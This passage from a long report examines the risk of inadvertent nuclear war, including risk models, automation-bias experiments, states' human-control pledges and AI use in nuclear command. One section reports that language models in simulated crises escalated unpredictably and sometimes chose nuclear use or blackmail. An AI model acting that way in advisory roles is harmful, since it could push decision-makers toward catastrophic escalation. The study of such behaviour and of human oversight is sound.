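| Average time to explain an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
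| Chance that a leader launches after a missile attack conference in calm times | One in three on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | No cases |

Decision time matters a great deal in the model. Russian leaders in a crisis most likely have 16 minutes to respond to missiles from American silos, but a minute at most if the missiles seem to come from a nearby submarine. If officers take 3.5 minutes on average to explain an alarm, about 1 percent of alarms are still unexplained after 16 minutes, compared with 75 percent after one minute.

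A computer drew values for the uncertain inputs 10,000 times. The preprint of June 2013, which differs significantly from the published article, gives these results:

| Yearly probability of inadvertent war | If leaders might launch at any time | If they would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| 90 percent interval | 0.02 to 7% | 0.001 to 5% |

The first interval runs from about one war in 5,000 years to one in 14 years. Barrett and colleagues advise giving less weight to particular values than to the ranges and trends.

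A rough calculation shows where much of the mean estimate comes from. No known alarm had led to an American missile attack conference in 37 years. With so little data, the model's formula in effect sets the rate of such conferences at about one in 37 years, almost regardless of the number of lesser alarms. Multiplying this rate by the one-in-three chance that the leader launches gives 0.9 percent a year, close to the calm-period share of the model's estimate. For crises, the average inputs are a 2.7 percent chance of a crisis and a 50 percent chance of a launch. If nearly every crisis produced an unexplained alarm, that would add about 1.3 percentage points.

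So the estimate depends heavily on two guesses about what leaders would do, and hardly any evidence supports either. The model counts the 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm as the one occasion on which a leader considered a launch and declined. If Podvig is right to doubt that Yeltsin made that decision, the model has no cases left, and its formula raises the average chance of a launch from one in three to one in two. Oddly, better evidence that the alarm was harmless would therefore increase the estimated risk.

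The model also treats Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones. If Russia would normally wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, as Podvig believes, much of the Russian half of the risk disappears. The alarm rates were 30 years old when Barrett and colleagues used them, and they suspect they overestimated the chance of a crisis, since most of the record comes from the Cold War. But they left out many ways the systems could fail. They also assumed that most of the inputs were unrelated, although a crisis could cause more false alarms.

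The model is probably more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting war. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, because leaders would have more time to work out what caused an alarm. This result depends on the modeled decision times, which are uncertain but have some basis in how far missiles fly. If both countries instead secretly took their forces off alert half the time, the risk would fall to 0.5 percent, but this result follows almost directly from the assumption that forces off alert cannot respond to a false alarm.

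Other estimates do little to narrow the range. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, put the yearly risk that deterrence between the United States and Russia fails at about 1 percent. Barrett and colleagues note that this is close to their median, but the agreement is weak support for their estimate because Hellman's figure covers every route to war and they took their crisis rate from him. Tegmark mentions guesses about a different risk, the yearly chance that humanity wipes itself out, which range from 0.01 to 1 percent, with some higher. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, judges that the existing estimates "differ widely and are all of questionable validity" because they rest on intuition or very simple analyses.

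Scouras also points out that even a remote yearly risk accumulates. Over 50 years, a constant risk of 0.02 percent a year would give a 1 percent chance of war, 0.9 percent would give about 36 percent, and 7 percent would give about 97 percent.

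## Whether a human decision is an independent check

A person who has to approve a launch reduces the risk from false alarms only if he rejects them more often than he rejects real ones. Take the earlier example of a calm period with ten convincing false alarms for every real attack. If an officer approves a share *s* of the real alarms and a share *q* of the false ones, then:

chance that an approved alarm is real = *s* / (*s* + 10*q*)

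If an officer approves 95 percent of alarms, whether real or false, an approved alarm has a 9 percent chance of being real, the same as before he reviewed it. If he approves 95 percent of real alarms but only 10 percent of false ones, that chance rises to 49 percent, and mistaken launches fall from one a century to one in 1,000 years.

The protection therefore depends mostly on *q*, how often the person approves when the machine is wrong. The person's performance on ordinary days, when the machine is right, is a poor guide to *q*.

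### What an independent check requires

The false alarms in the example had already passed every test available to the officers on duty. A second person looking at the same screen would have no grounds for rejecting them. To be an independent check, he needs:

- separate information, which reached him by a route that the fault did not affect;
- enough time to get that information and compare it with the alarm;
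- the competence to doubt, which means knowing how the machine can fail and what its failures look like;
- permission to refuse, so that he can withhold approval without disobeying an order.

A person can have formal control of a system without understanding how it will respond. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing everyone on board. The pilots had manual control but did not understand how the plane's automation would respond. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, similarly warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control a system.

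### Experiments on following a machine that is wrong

In an experiment on automation bias published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students track a moving target in a simple flight simulator while watching a map and four gauges. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told these students that the map and gauges were always right but that the aid sometimes made mistakes.

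According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and students who had it missed 41 percent of those six on average, compared with 3 percent for students without an aid. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed 65 percent of these wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

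The students with the aid still performed better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. An organization that counted only total errors would have been pleased with the aid. The students underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct when 94 percent were. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors.

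Professional pilots made a similar mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. They knew of five other indicators they could check, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Other research suggests that experts doing their own jobs would make fewer errors than the students did. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and had reason to hurry. The evidence for bias was much weaker in studies where experts did work that resembled their real jobs, which included all four studies that found no bias.

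Warning officers are experts, but they deal with harmless events every week and have never seen a real attack. They may also serve for years without a convincing false alarm. A review of earlier research found that people more often make the error of relying too much on an automated aid when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

### Experiments on military decisions

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal publication 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide, in seven or ten seconds, whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the advice was correct and how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested.

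In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After advice from AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, because changing an answer is only a mistake if the advice is wrong. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. But a president may be in a similar position, with far less experience of judging missile warnings than the officers who brief him.

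*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier study. To isolate automation bias, it looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
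| Average score in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials analyzed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials analyzed | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is closest to *q*. Its 95 percent interval for the cadets runs from about 4 to 12 percent, so they were clearly less prone to this error than the public. Their training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show this. The cadets were all American volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

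Cadets were also almost twice as likely to change their answers when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but less reassuring for a system like the one Petrov used, which gave a false alarm its highest reliability rating.

Skitka's students followed wrong instructions far more often than either group in the aircraft experiments. One likely reason is that the aircraft participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, while the students could respond to the aid without looking at the gauges. The experiments differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But a warning officer's position is closer to the students', because the alarm usually comes before he has formed an opinion.

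### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery mistook the plane for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

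Horowitz and colleagues write that in both cases people had the final authority to fire and trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot units.

Automation bias was not the only cause. A British defense minister told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defense and that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed (Caplin, 2004). That equipment answers a radar with a signal that marks the plane as friendly. Without the signal, the crew lacked the evidence most likely to contradict the computer. They also believed that a missile was heading for them and could destroy their radar and kill them if they waited. A president who expects to lose his silo missiles if he waits is under similar pressure.

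The four conditions help to explain why people stopped some false alarms and not others. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| | Separate information | Time | Competence to doubt | Permission to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command posts, November 1979 | Yes, data straight from sensors | About six minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Strategic Air Command's duty officer, June 1980 | Yes | Under two minutes | Yes | No, he had orders to alert the bombers |
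| Petrov, 1983 | Very little | About ten minutes | Yes, he knew the software | Yes |
| Patriot crews, 2003 | Little | Very short | Weak | Yes |
| American silo crews | None about the attack | About two minutes | None about the attack | No |

The duty officer's problem was his instructions, not automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, and say that if the rules tell people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the commanders who wrote the rules are at fault.

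### Rejecting a machine that is right

People can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz and colleagues describe research by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey in which people chose between forecasts made by humans and by an algorithm. Participants often preferred the human forecasts even after seeing the algorithm do better. They also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person after seeing one make a mistake.

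This behavior was common in the aircraft experiments. About half the advice was correct, so the figures imply that both the cadets and the public rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted their first answers. Kahn and colleagues caution that some participants may simply have been confident in those answers. The cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong advice, but no better at accepting correct advice.

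Kahn and colleagues give the real case of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Poor software design probably also contributed.

Distrust of a nuclear warning system is safer than trust only when the system reports an attack, since an officer who disbelieves the report will usually hold fire. If leaders in a crisis are convinced that an attack is coming and the sensors show nothing, distrust could lead them to launch. Repeated false alarms could make this more likely, since each one gives people another reason to dismiss what the sensors show.

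### When the machine's data come from people

A computer's conclusion is not an independent check on leaders' fears if those fears have influenced its data. In the late 1970s, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed a computer model called VRYAN, after the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The model compared the overall strength of the Soviet Union and the United States, rather than detecting missiles, to warn Soviet leaders if their country was becoming weak enough to invite an attack.

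An advisory board to the American president described the model in a secret report in 1990. The model reportedly used about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data to score Soviet strength relative to American strength, which was set at 100. Soviet officials thought their country would be safe at 60 but in serious danger at 40. By 1984, the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

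KGB officers abroad collected signs of preparation for war, such as lights on late at night in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later said that Moscow had asked for alarming information, so officers reported it without believing it. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

If reports like these went into the model, they would have lowered the score, which would then have reflected the leaders' own suspicions. The leaders might have seen that the score agreed with the intelligence reports without realizing that it depended on them. Nobody outside the system knows how much slanted reporting changed the score. The Soviet economy really was falling behind, so an honest model might also have shown a decline. But even an accurate low score would have been evidence of Soviet weakness, not of an American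 plan to attack.

### What past refusals can show

Officers rejected the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and no mistaken launch has ever happened. Defenders of human control can cite this record as evidence that the check has worked. It shows that people can refuse, sometimes with poor information and a loud siren sounding, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would refuse.

Historians call an event a near miss because something stopped it from leading to nuclear war. If an officer had confirmed a false alarm and war had followed, the case would not be on a list of near misses, and there might be nobody left to compile one. If officers confirmed half of all convincing false alarms, the chance of five refusals in a row would be only about 3 percent. But if every confirmation led to a war that destroyed the archives, any archive that survived would contain only refusals, however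 often officers confirmed false alarms.

The real selection effect is weaker, because a wrong confirmation would usually have met other barriers before a launch. Historians should therefore be able to find cases in which people accepted a false report and someone else stopped the process. They have found a few. In the mid-1970s, for example, a Soviet command center obeyed a false order to go on combat alert.

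That incident is unusually useful because Podvig reports how many centers received the order. About 30 did, and one obeyed, or 3 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 17 percent, even if each center decided independently. The American record of conferences is also complete. Officers held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, and none became a missile attack conference. This suggests that fewer than about 2 percent of such alarms would go that far, although most of these were easy to reject.

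Nobody has a comparable count for the most important kind of false alarm, in which several sensors wrongly agree during a crisis. Nor can anyone estimate the rate from the Patriot shootdowns, which people remember because they went wrong.

### How to make the check more independent

Adding a second person is the most obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is poor. In another experiment by Skitka, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the pairs followed as many wrong instructions as the students who worked alone. Two people watching the same display get the same information, and each may leave the checking to the other. A second officer probably helps more if his data come by another route, as they did for the command posts in 1979.

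Reminders did not clearly reduce the errors either, whether students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction or learned in training that they had to verify each one. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation made no difference to how many events they missed when the aid was silent.

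Displays that show measurements should also help. In three further studies, Skitka gave students written scenarios in which a computer and traditional gauges disagreed. When the students saw both readings and were told how reliable each source was, they showed no general preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator followed wrong instructions mainly because they did not look at the gauges, rather than because they looked and disbelieved them.

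These studies also found a separate bias toward action. In one of them, students had to decide whether to shut down a nuclear reactor when only one source reported overheating. They tended to shut it down even when that source was the less reliable one, and the tendency was stronger when doing nothing could release radiation. A better display would not remove this bias. It is fairly safe in a reactor, where a shutdown loses only money and electricity, but it would be dangerous in a leader who sees launching as the way to avoid a loss.

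The difference between the students and the aircraft participants suggests another safeguard. An officer could examine the measurements and record his own judgment before the computer shows its conclusion. This would take time, and he might cling to his first answer, as the cadets seem to have done. To limit the delay, one officer could judge the measurements alone while another works with the computer.

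Drills should include false alarms, because officers who practise only with simulated attacks learn to treat every alarm as real. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Patriot operators now train on scenarios like the 2003 shootdowns. Unannounced drills could also be used to estimate *q*, the chance that an officer accepts a false alarm, which can't be estimated from the historical record. If officers rejected 60 realistic false alarms without a mistake, it would be reasonable to conclude that *q* is below about 5 percent for alarms of that kind. Engineers would have to keep the simulated data out of the live warning computers, which NORAD failed to do in 1979. The drills would also have to include simulated attacks, or officers could get a perfect score by rejecting every alarm.

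Officers have to be free to refuse in practice as well as under the rules. An officer who expects a reprimand for wrongly doubting an alarm, but not for passing on a false one, has a reason to pass on alarms they doubt. Commanders could change this by reviewing both kinds of error in the same way and letting officers report that they are unsure.

More time makes all these measures easier, but it helps most when new evidence arrives during it. An extra minute before the radars can detect anything lets a president think for longer, but with little new information. A president who can wait until the missiles should have landed can check whether they did, which is the only test that does not depend on the warning computers. If the attack is real, however, the country will have suffered the strike by then.

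## What states have promised about human control, and what machines do now

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and describes them as a "broad but loose consensus". It has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Most of the statements are promises that a person will make the decision, but they hardly cover what that person needs to notice that a machine is wrong, such as separate information and time to check it.

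### The commitments and their legal force

Several of the promises come from meetings on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members hold a conference every few years to review it.

| Date | Who | Key words | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defense AI strategy |
| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Working paper for the NPT conference |
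| October 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Nuclear Posture Review |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement after a meeting of Presidents Biden and Xi |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Section 1638 of the annual defense law |
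| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications | Resolution |
| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Report to the NPT conference |
| November 2026 | United States, China | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes | A US official's account of a meeting |

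The working paper, the posture review and the NPT report are statements of national policy, not treaties, so a later government could change that policy without anyone else's agreement. The American policy has lasted through one change of president so far; the Trump administration restated it in May 2026.

Section 1638 is the only commitment in the table that is in a statute, so only Congress can repeal it. But it declares a "policy" that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action. That is weaker than a prohibition, and the clause sets no penalty.

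Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their understanding on television the next day, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers much more than nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", which could equally be a proposal or an agreement (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the arrangement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two presidents had also agreed in September to set up a channel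 for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen for a summit. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI or set a date for the dialogue. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

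### Russia, the other nuclear powers and the UN vote

Russia has mostly made its own rules for military AI. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint". It also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia wrote that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and that its highest leaders exercise strict oversight.

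In a November 2025 white paper, China called for people to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for relevant weapons systems to stay under human control. India's foreign secretary promised in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Pakistan supports the principle and has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it.

Russia has a point that the terms are unclear. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". SIPRI sees this as an obstacle to progress, while Russia sees it as a reason to leave the terms out of agreements. Without definitions, even a very permissive arrangement can count as human control. If Yarynich described Perimeter correctly, officers in a bunker make the final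 decision, so Russia could leave the system switched on for years without breaking any promise in the table.

The General Assembly tried to get a broader commitment. Its disarmament committee approved a draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The resolution does not bind member states.

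No nuclear-armed state voted for it. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a Russian news report, attributes these votes to vague language that could restrict military development. This explanation resembles Russia's earlier complaint, but the report is a weak source for the motives of nine governments.

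One difference in wording may have mattered. The resolution calls for human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems themselves, according to the text in a briefing book by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). A state that accepts human control over a launch decision could still object to that, because the systems include a great deal of software that nobody supervises step by step. But the United States, the United Kingdom and France had already promised human involvement in "informing" decisions, so their own policy was not far from the text they rejected. The resolution also put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026.

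### What a government could automate without breaking its promises

Suppose one program combines satellite and radar data into one assessment, another predicts how the enemy will act, a third drafts strike options, and a fourth recommends one. The president spends two minutes reading the recommendation and gives the order. This would be consistent with the US–China statement of 2024, because a human made the decision. If crews carried out the order by hand, it would also be consistent with the human-action clause in Section 1638, which concerns what happens after the president has decided.

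The American, British and French promise of 2022 goes further because it also covers "informing" the decision. How much further is unclear, because an officer who watches the combined assessment on a screen is involved in some sense, even if he cannot check it.

The American phrase "in the loop" is stricter, at least as written. The Defense Department's 2012 definition applies to weapons that need a human operator to select and authorize specific targets, but a warning system has no target to authorize. If the phrase means that nothing moves to the next step until a person acts, it would forbid computers from passing on warnings automatically, as NORAD's did in 1979. If it only requires people to read the warnings, it forbids almost nothing. According to the Arms Control Association's factsheet, states have no agreed guidelines on using AI tools in nuclear operations, and as of July 2026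 there were no known active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

The promises are least suited to machines that predict an adversary's launch. American military planners use the phrase "left of launch" for measures taken before an enemy missile leaves the ground, such as disabling its launcher with a cyberattack. A prediction is harder to check than a warning because no missile is in flight for infrared satellites and radar to detect. Petrov could relax once the missiles should have landed, but a prediction that an enemy will attack "soon" has no such deadline. If nothing happens, its users may conclude that the enemy has postponed the attack.

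A government that believed a false prediction might attack the launchers with conventional weapons, and the enemy might then fire any missiles it had left. The conventional attack would not involve a decision to use nuclear weapons, so the 2024 statement would not cover it. Bessent's version of the 2026 understanding would cover any "major" operation but would require only that a person take part.

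### What official statements reveal about present use

American commanders have confirmed that they use AI but have given little detail about what it does. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted two of them in a July speech (Kimball (2026), *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). In October 2024, the head of the nuclear forces said that advanced AI provides "decision advantage" and improves deterrence, and he saw potential for integrating conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. His successor said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to Strategic Command's mission and help it analyze "vast data streams".

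The second statement is good evidence that Strategic Command uses AI now, but weak evidence of where it does so. The commander was describing an initiative to build an "AI-first" workforce, and "vast data streams" could mean readings from warning sensors or the maintenance records of bombers. Neither quotation shows that AI is involved in judging whether an attack is under way.

In June, the independent analysts Michael Depp and Paul Scharre (a co-author of *A Stable Nuclear Future?*) told War on the Rocks (2026) that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said the Pentagon is concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. Their only nuclear example was cybersecurity for the command system. They added that the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent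 operations in Iran.

This is compatible with what the commanders said, because a tool can be useful to Strategic Command without being a high priority for the Pentagon. Even as a low priority, AI could influence nuclear decisions indirectly. If officers use it to analyze intelligence about a rival's forces in a conventional war, they will have the same analysis in front of them if the war threatens to become nuclear.

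The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* makes the stronger claim that AI is increasingly entering the systems that predict a nuclear launch and identify which enemy assets to disable first. It infers this from government documents, contracting records and statements by commanders. One of the documents, a 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and Navy, uses the phrase "left-of-launch". The quoted passage discusses missile defense and does not mention AI, so it shows an interest in acting before launch but is not evidence that AI is involved. The inference may well be right, since prediction is an obvious use for programs that sift intelligence, but a contract to develop a tool does not establish that anyone relies on it in nuclear command.

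ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with former American officials, describes AI as "starting to creep into" command and early warning. The remark deserves some weight because one of the officials, Chris McGuire, was the State Department's lead expert on US–Russian nuclear arms control policy, but it is general and comes from people who have left office.

Less is known about other countries. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) reports that techniques "falling under the umbrella" of AI are already part of the command systems of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes. These techniques can include the hand-written rules that such systems have used for decades. The same report calls modern deep learning a different and larger challenge. Chinese research on combining sensor data shows what engineers there want to build, but not what the military has installed.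 The Russian and Chinese statements on human control cover who decides, but not what software the warning centers run.

### What language models did in simulated crises

Most of the experimental evidence on machines that give advice, rather than detect missiles, concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five such models, all now long out of date, play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

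Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises in 2026. Pravda.Ru reports that the models resorted to "nuclear blackmail or escalation" in 95 percent of the scenarios. This figure is secondhand, and it combines threats with actions, although a leader may make a threat to avoid a war. The setting of a nuclear crisis game also encourages nuclear threats. We would need to see how people played the same games to know whether the models were unusually aggressive.

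These results have little bearing on a program that classifies flashes of infrared light, because it doesn't choose between threatening and backing down, and engineers can measure its errors against known launches and known clouds. A language model that helps a staff officer draft options could influence that choice, and its errors are harder to catch because radar data can't show whether a recommendation is wise. The president would still make the decision, so most of the promises would hold even if every option on the list came from a model that tends to escalate.

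No official statement quoted here confirms that anyone uses language models this way in nuclear command. But in December 2025 the Pentagon gave its staff access to general AI tools through the GenAI.mil platform, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg's summary of a Foreign Affairs essay by Erin Dumbacher. An officer could ask such a tool about a rival's intentions even if no one had decided to use AI in nuclear planning.

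### Remedies in dispute

Almost everyone in this debate wants to keep a human in the loop, but they disagree about what to add to that principle. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), the Arms Control Association calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that every nuclear-armed state should conduct independent, periodic reviews of how its systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. States have held such reviews before, but she says AI undermines three of their assumptions: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. She adds that advanced AI developers generally don't understand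 nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

A government can start a review without a treaty or a rival's consent. Reviewers could trace whether each AI tool's output reaches the people who assess an attack, which would uncover indirect routes that a rule about "the launch decision" doesn't cover. The outside commission that Odom wanted in 1980 would have been a similar check. But the government that orders a review also decides whether to publish the findings and whether to act on them, and a secret review does nothing to reassure a rival.

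**Reporting and verification.** *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes regular reporting on AI tools and independent audits. Reports could at least reveal which functions a state considers acceptable for AI. Checking the reports is much harder, because satellites that can count silos cannot inspect software, and no nuclear power is likely to let foreigners read its launch programs. Hardware might be easier for an outside inspector to check. Pravda.Ru describes a proposal to physically separate launch systems from networks that run analytical AI, connecting them only through "data diodes", devices that let information pass in one direction. The final step would still rely on mechanical locks that need two keys.

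A data diode would keep a faulty or hostile program from reaching back into other systems, but it would not improve the information that passes in the permitted direction. It would have let through the false missile counts that NORAD sent out in 1980.

Dumbacher argues that people must keep control of early-warning systems until engineers solve problems such as hallucination, when a language model produces false information. John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, urges caution across nuclear operations. He writes in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis, and that there may be "no better case for applying the precautionary principle". He has also warned that combining many data sources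 may create "false confidence" in the result.

Others, including the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, would accept AI in early warning if governments introduce it responsibly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* identifies benefits in planning and predictive maintenance, provided that people still make the critical judgments. Maintenance is easier to accept because wrongly predicting that a part is worn out wastes a mechanic's time, whereas a program that drafts war plans can affect what a president thinks is possible.

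Under a complete ban, states would avoid relying on programs that nobody can test on a real attack, but they would also give up software that might prevent false alarms like the one Petrov faced. Supporters would have to say which software the ban covers, since early warning already depends on computers.

A narrower rule might partly address both concerns. Governments could let a learning program flag an alarm as possibly false but never raise one, and show officers its assessment only after the satellites and radars had reported separately. The program could not start a false alarm, but it could lead officers to dismiss a real attack, so a state that fears missed attacks more than false alarms would probably reject the rule.

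## Whether one mistaken launch could end civilization

How much a state should give up to avoid a mistaken launch depends on how much harm the launch would do. Estimates range from one ruined city to the death of most of humanity, partly because people have different launches and different outcomes in mind.

Mass death means that a war kills hundreds of millions of people or more. Civilization collapses if survivors in most of the world can no longer run states, long-distance trade and modern industry, and do not rebuild them for generations. Extinction means that nobody survives. Mass death can happen without collapse. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but Europe's kingdoms, towns and trade continued. Collapse can also happen without extinction, since it could leave a billion people alive.

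Several steps would have to follow a mistaken launch to produce the worst of these outcomes. The ratings below are rough judgments, and each assumes that the step above it has happened.

| Step | How certain it is |
|---|---|
| An error leads to a launch order | It has never happened, and estimates of the yearly chance of inadvertent war vary several hundredfold |
| The missiles fire | Nearly certain |
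| The other side fires back | Very likely after a large salvo, uncertain after a single missile |
| Cities burn | Depends on the targets |
| Soot cools the climate | Disputed for a small war, more likely for a large one |
| Harvests fail | Very likely if the cooling is severe |
| Societies do not recover | Unknown |

### How many weapons there are

The most widely used count of nuclear weapons is the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). It estimates that nine countries had about 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed, meaning they were on missiles or at bases with aircraft that could deliver them. Roughly 2,100 American, Russian, British and French warheads were on high alert, ready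 for use at short notice.

| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | Few or none | 510 | 510 |

SIPRI gives the same number of deployed warheads and estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert. The Federation's researchers also contribute to SIPRI's yearbook, so the two sources are not independent. Governments keep the exact numbers secret, and France announced in 2026 that it would stop publishing its own.

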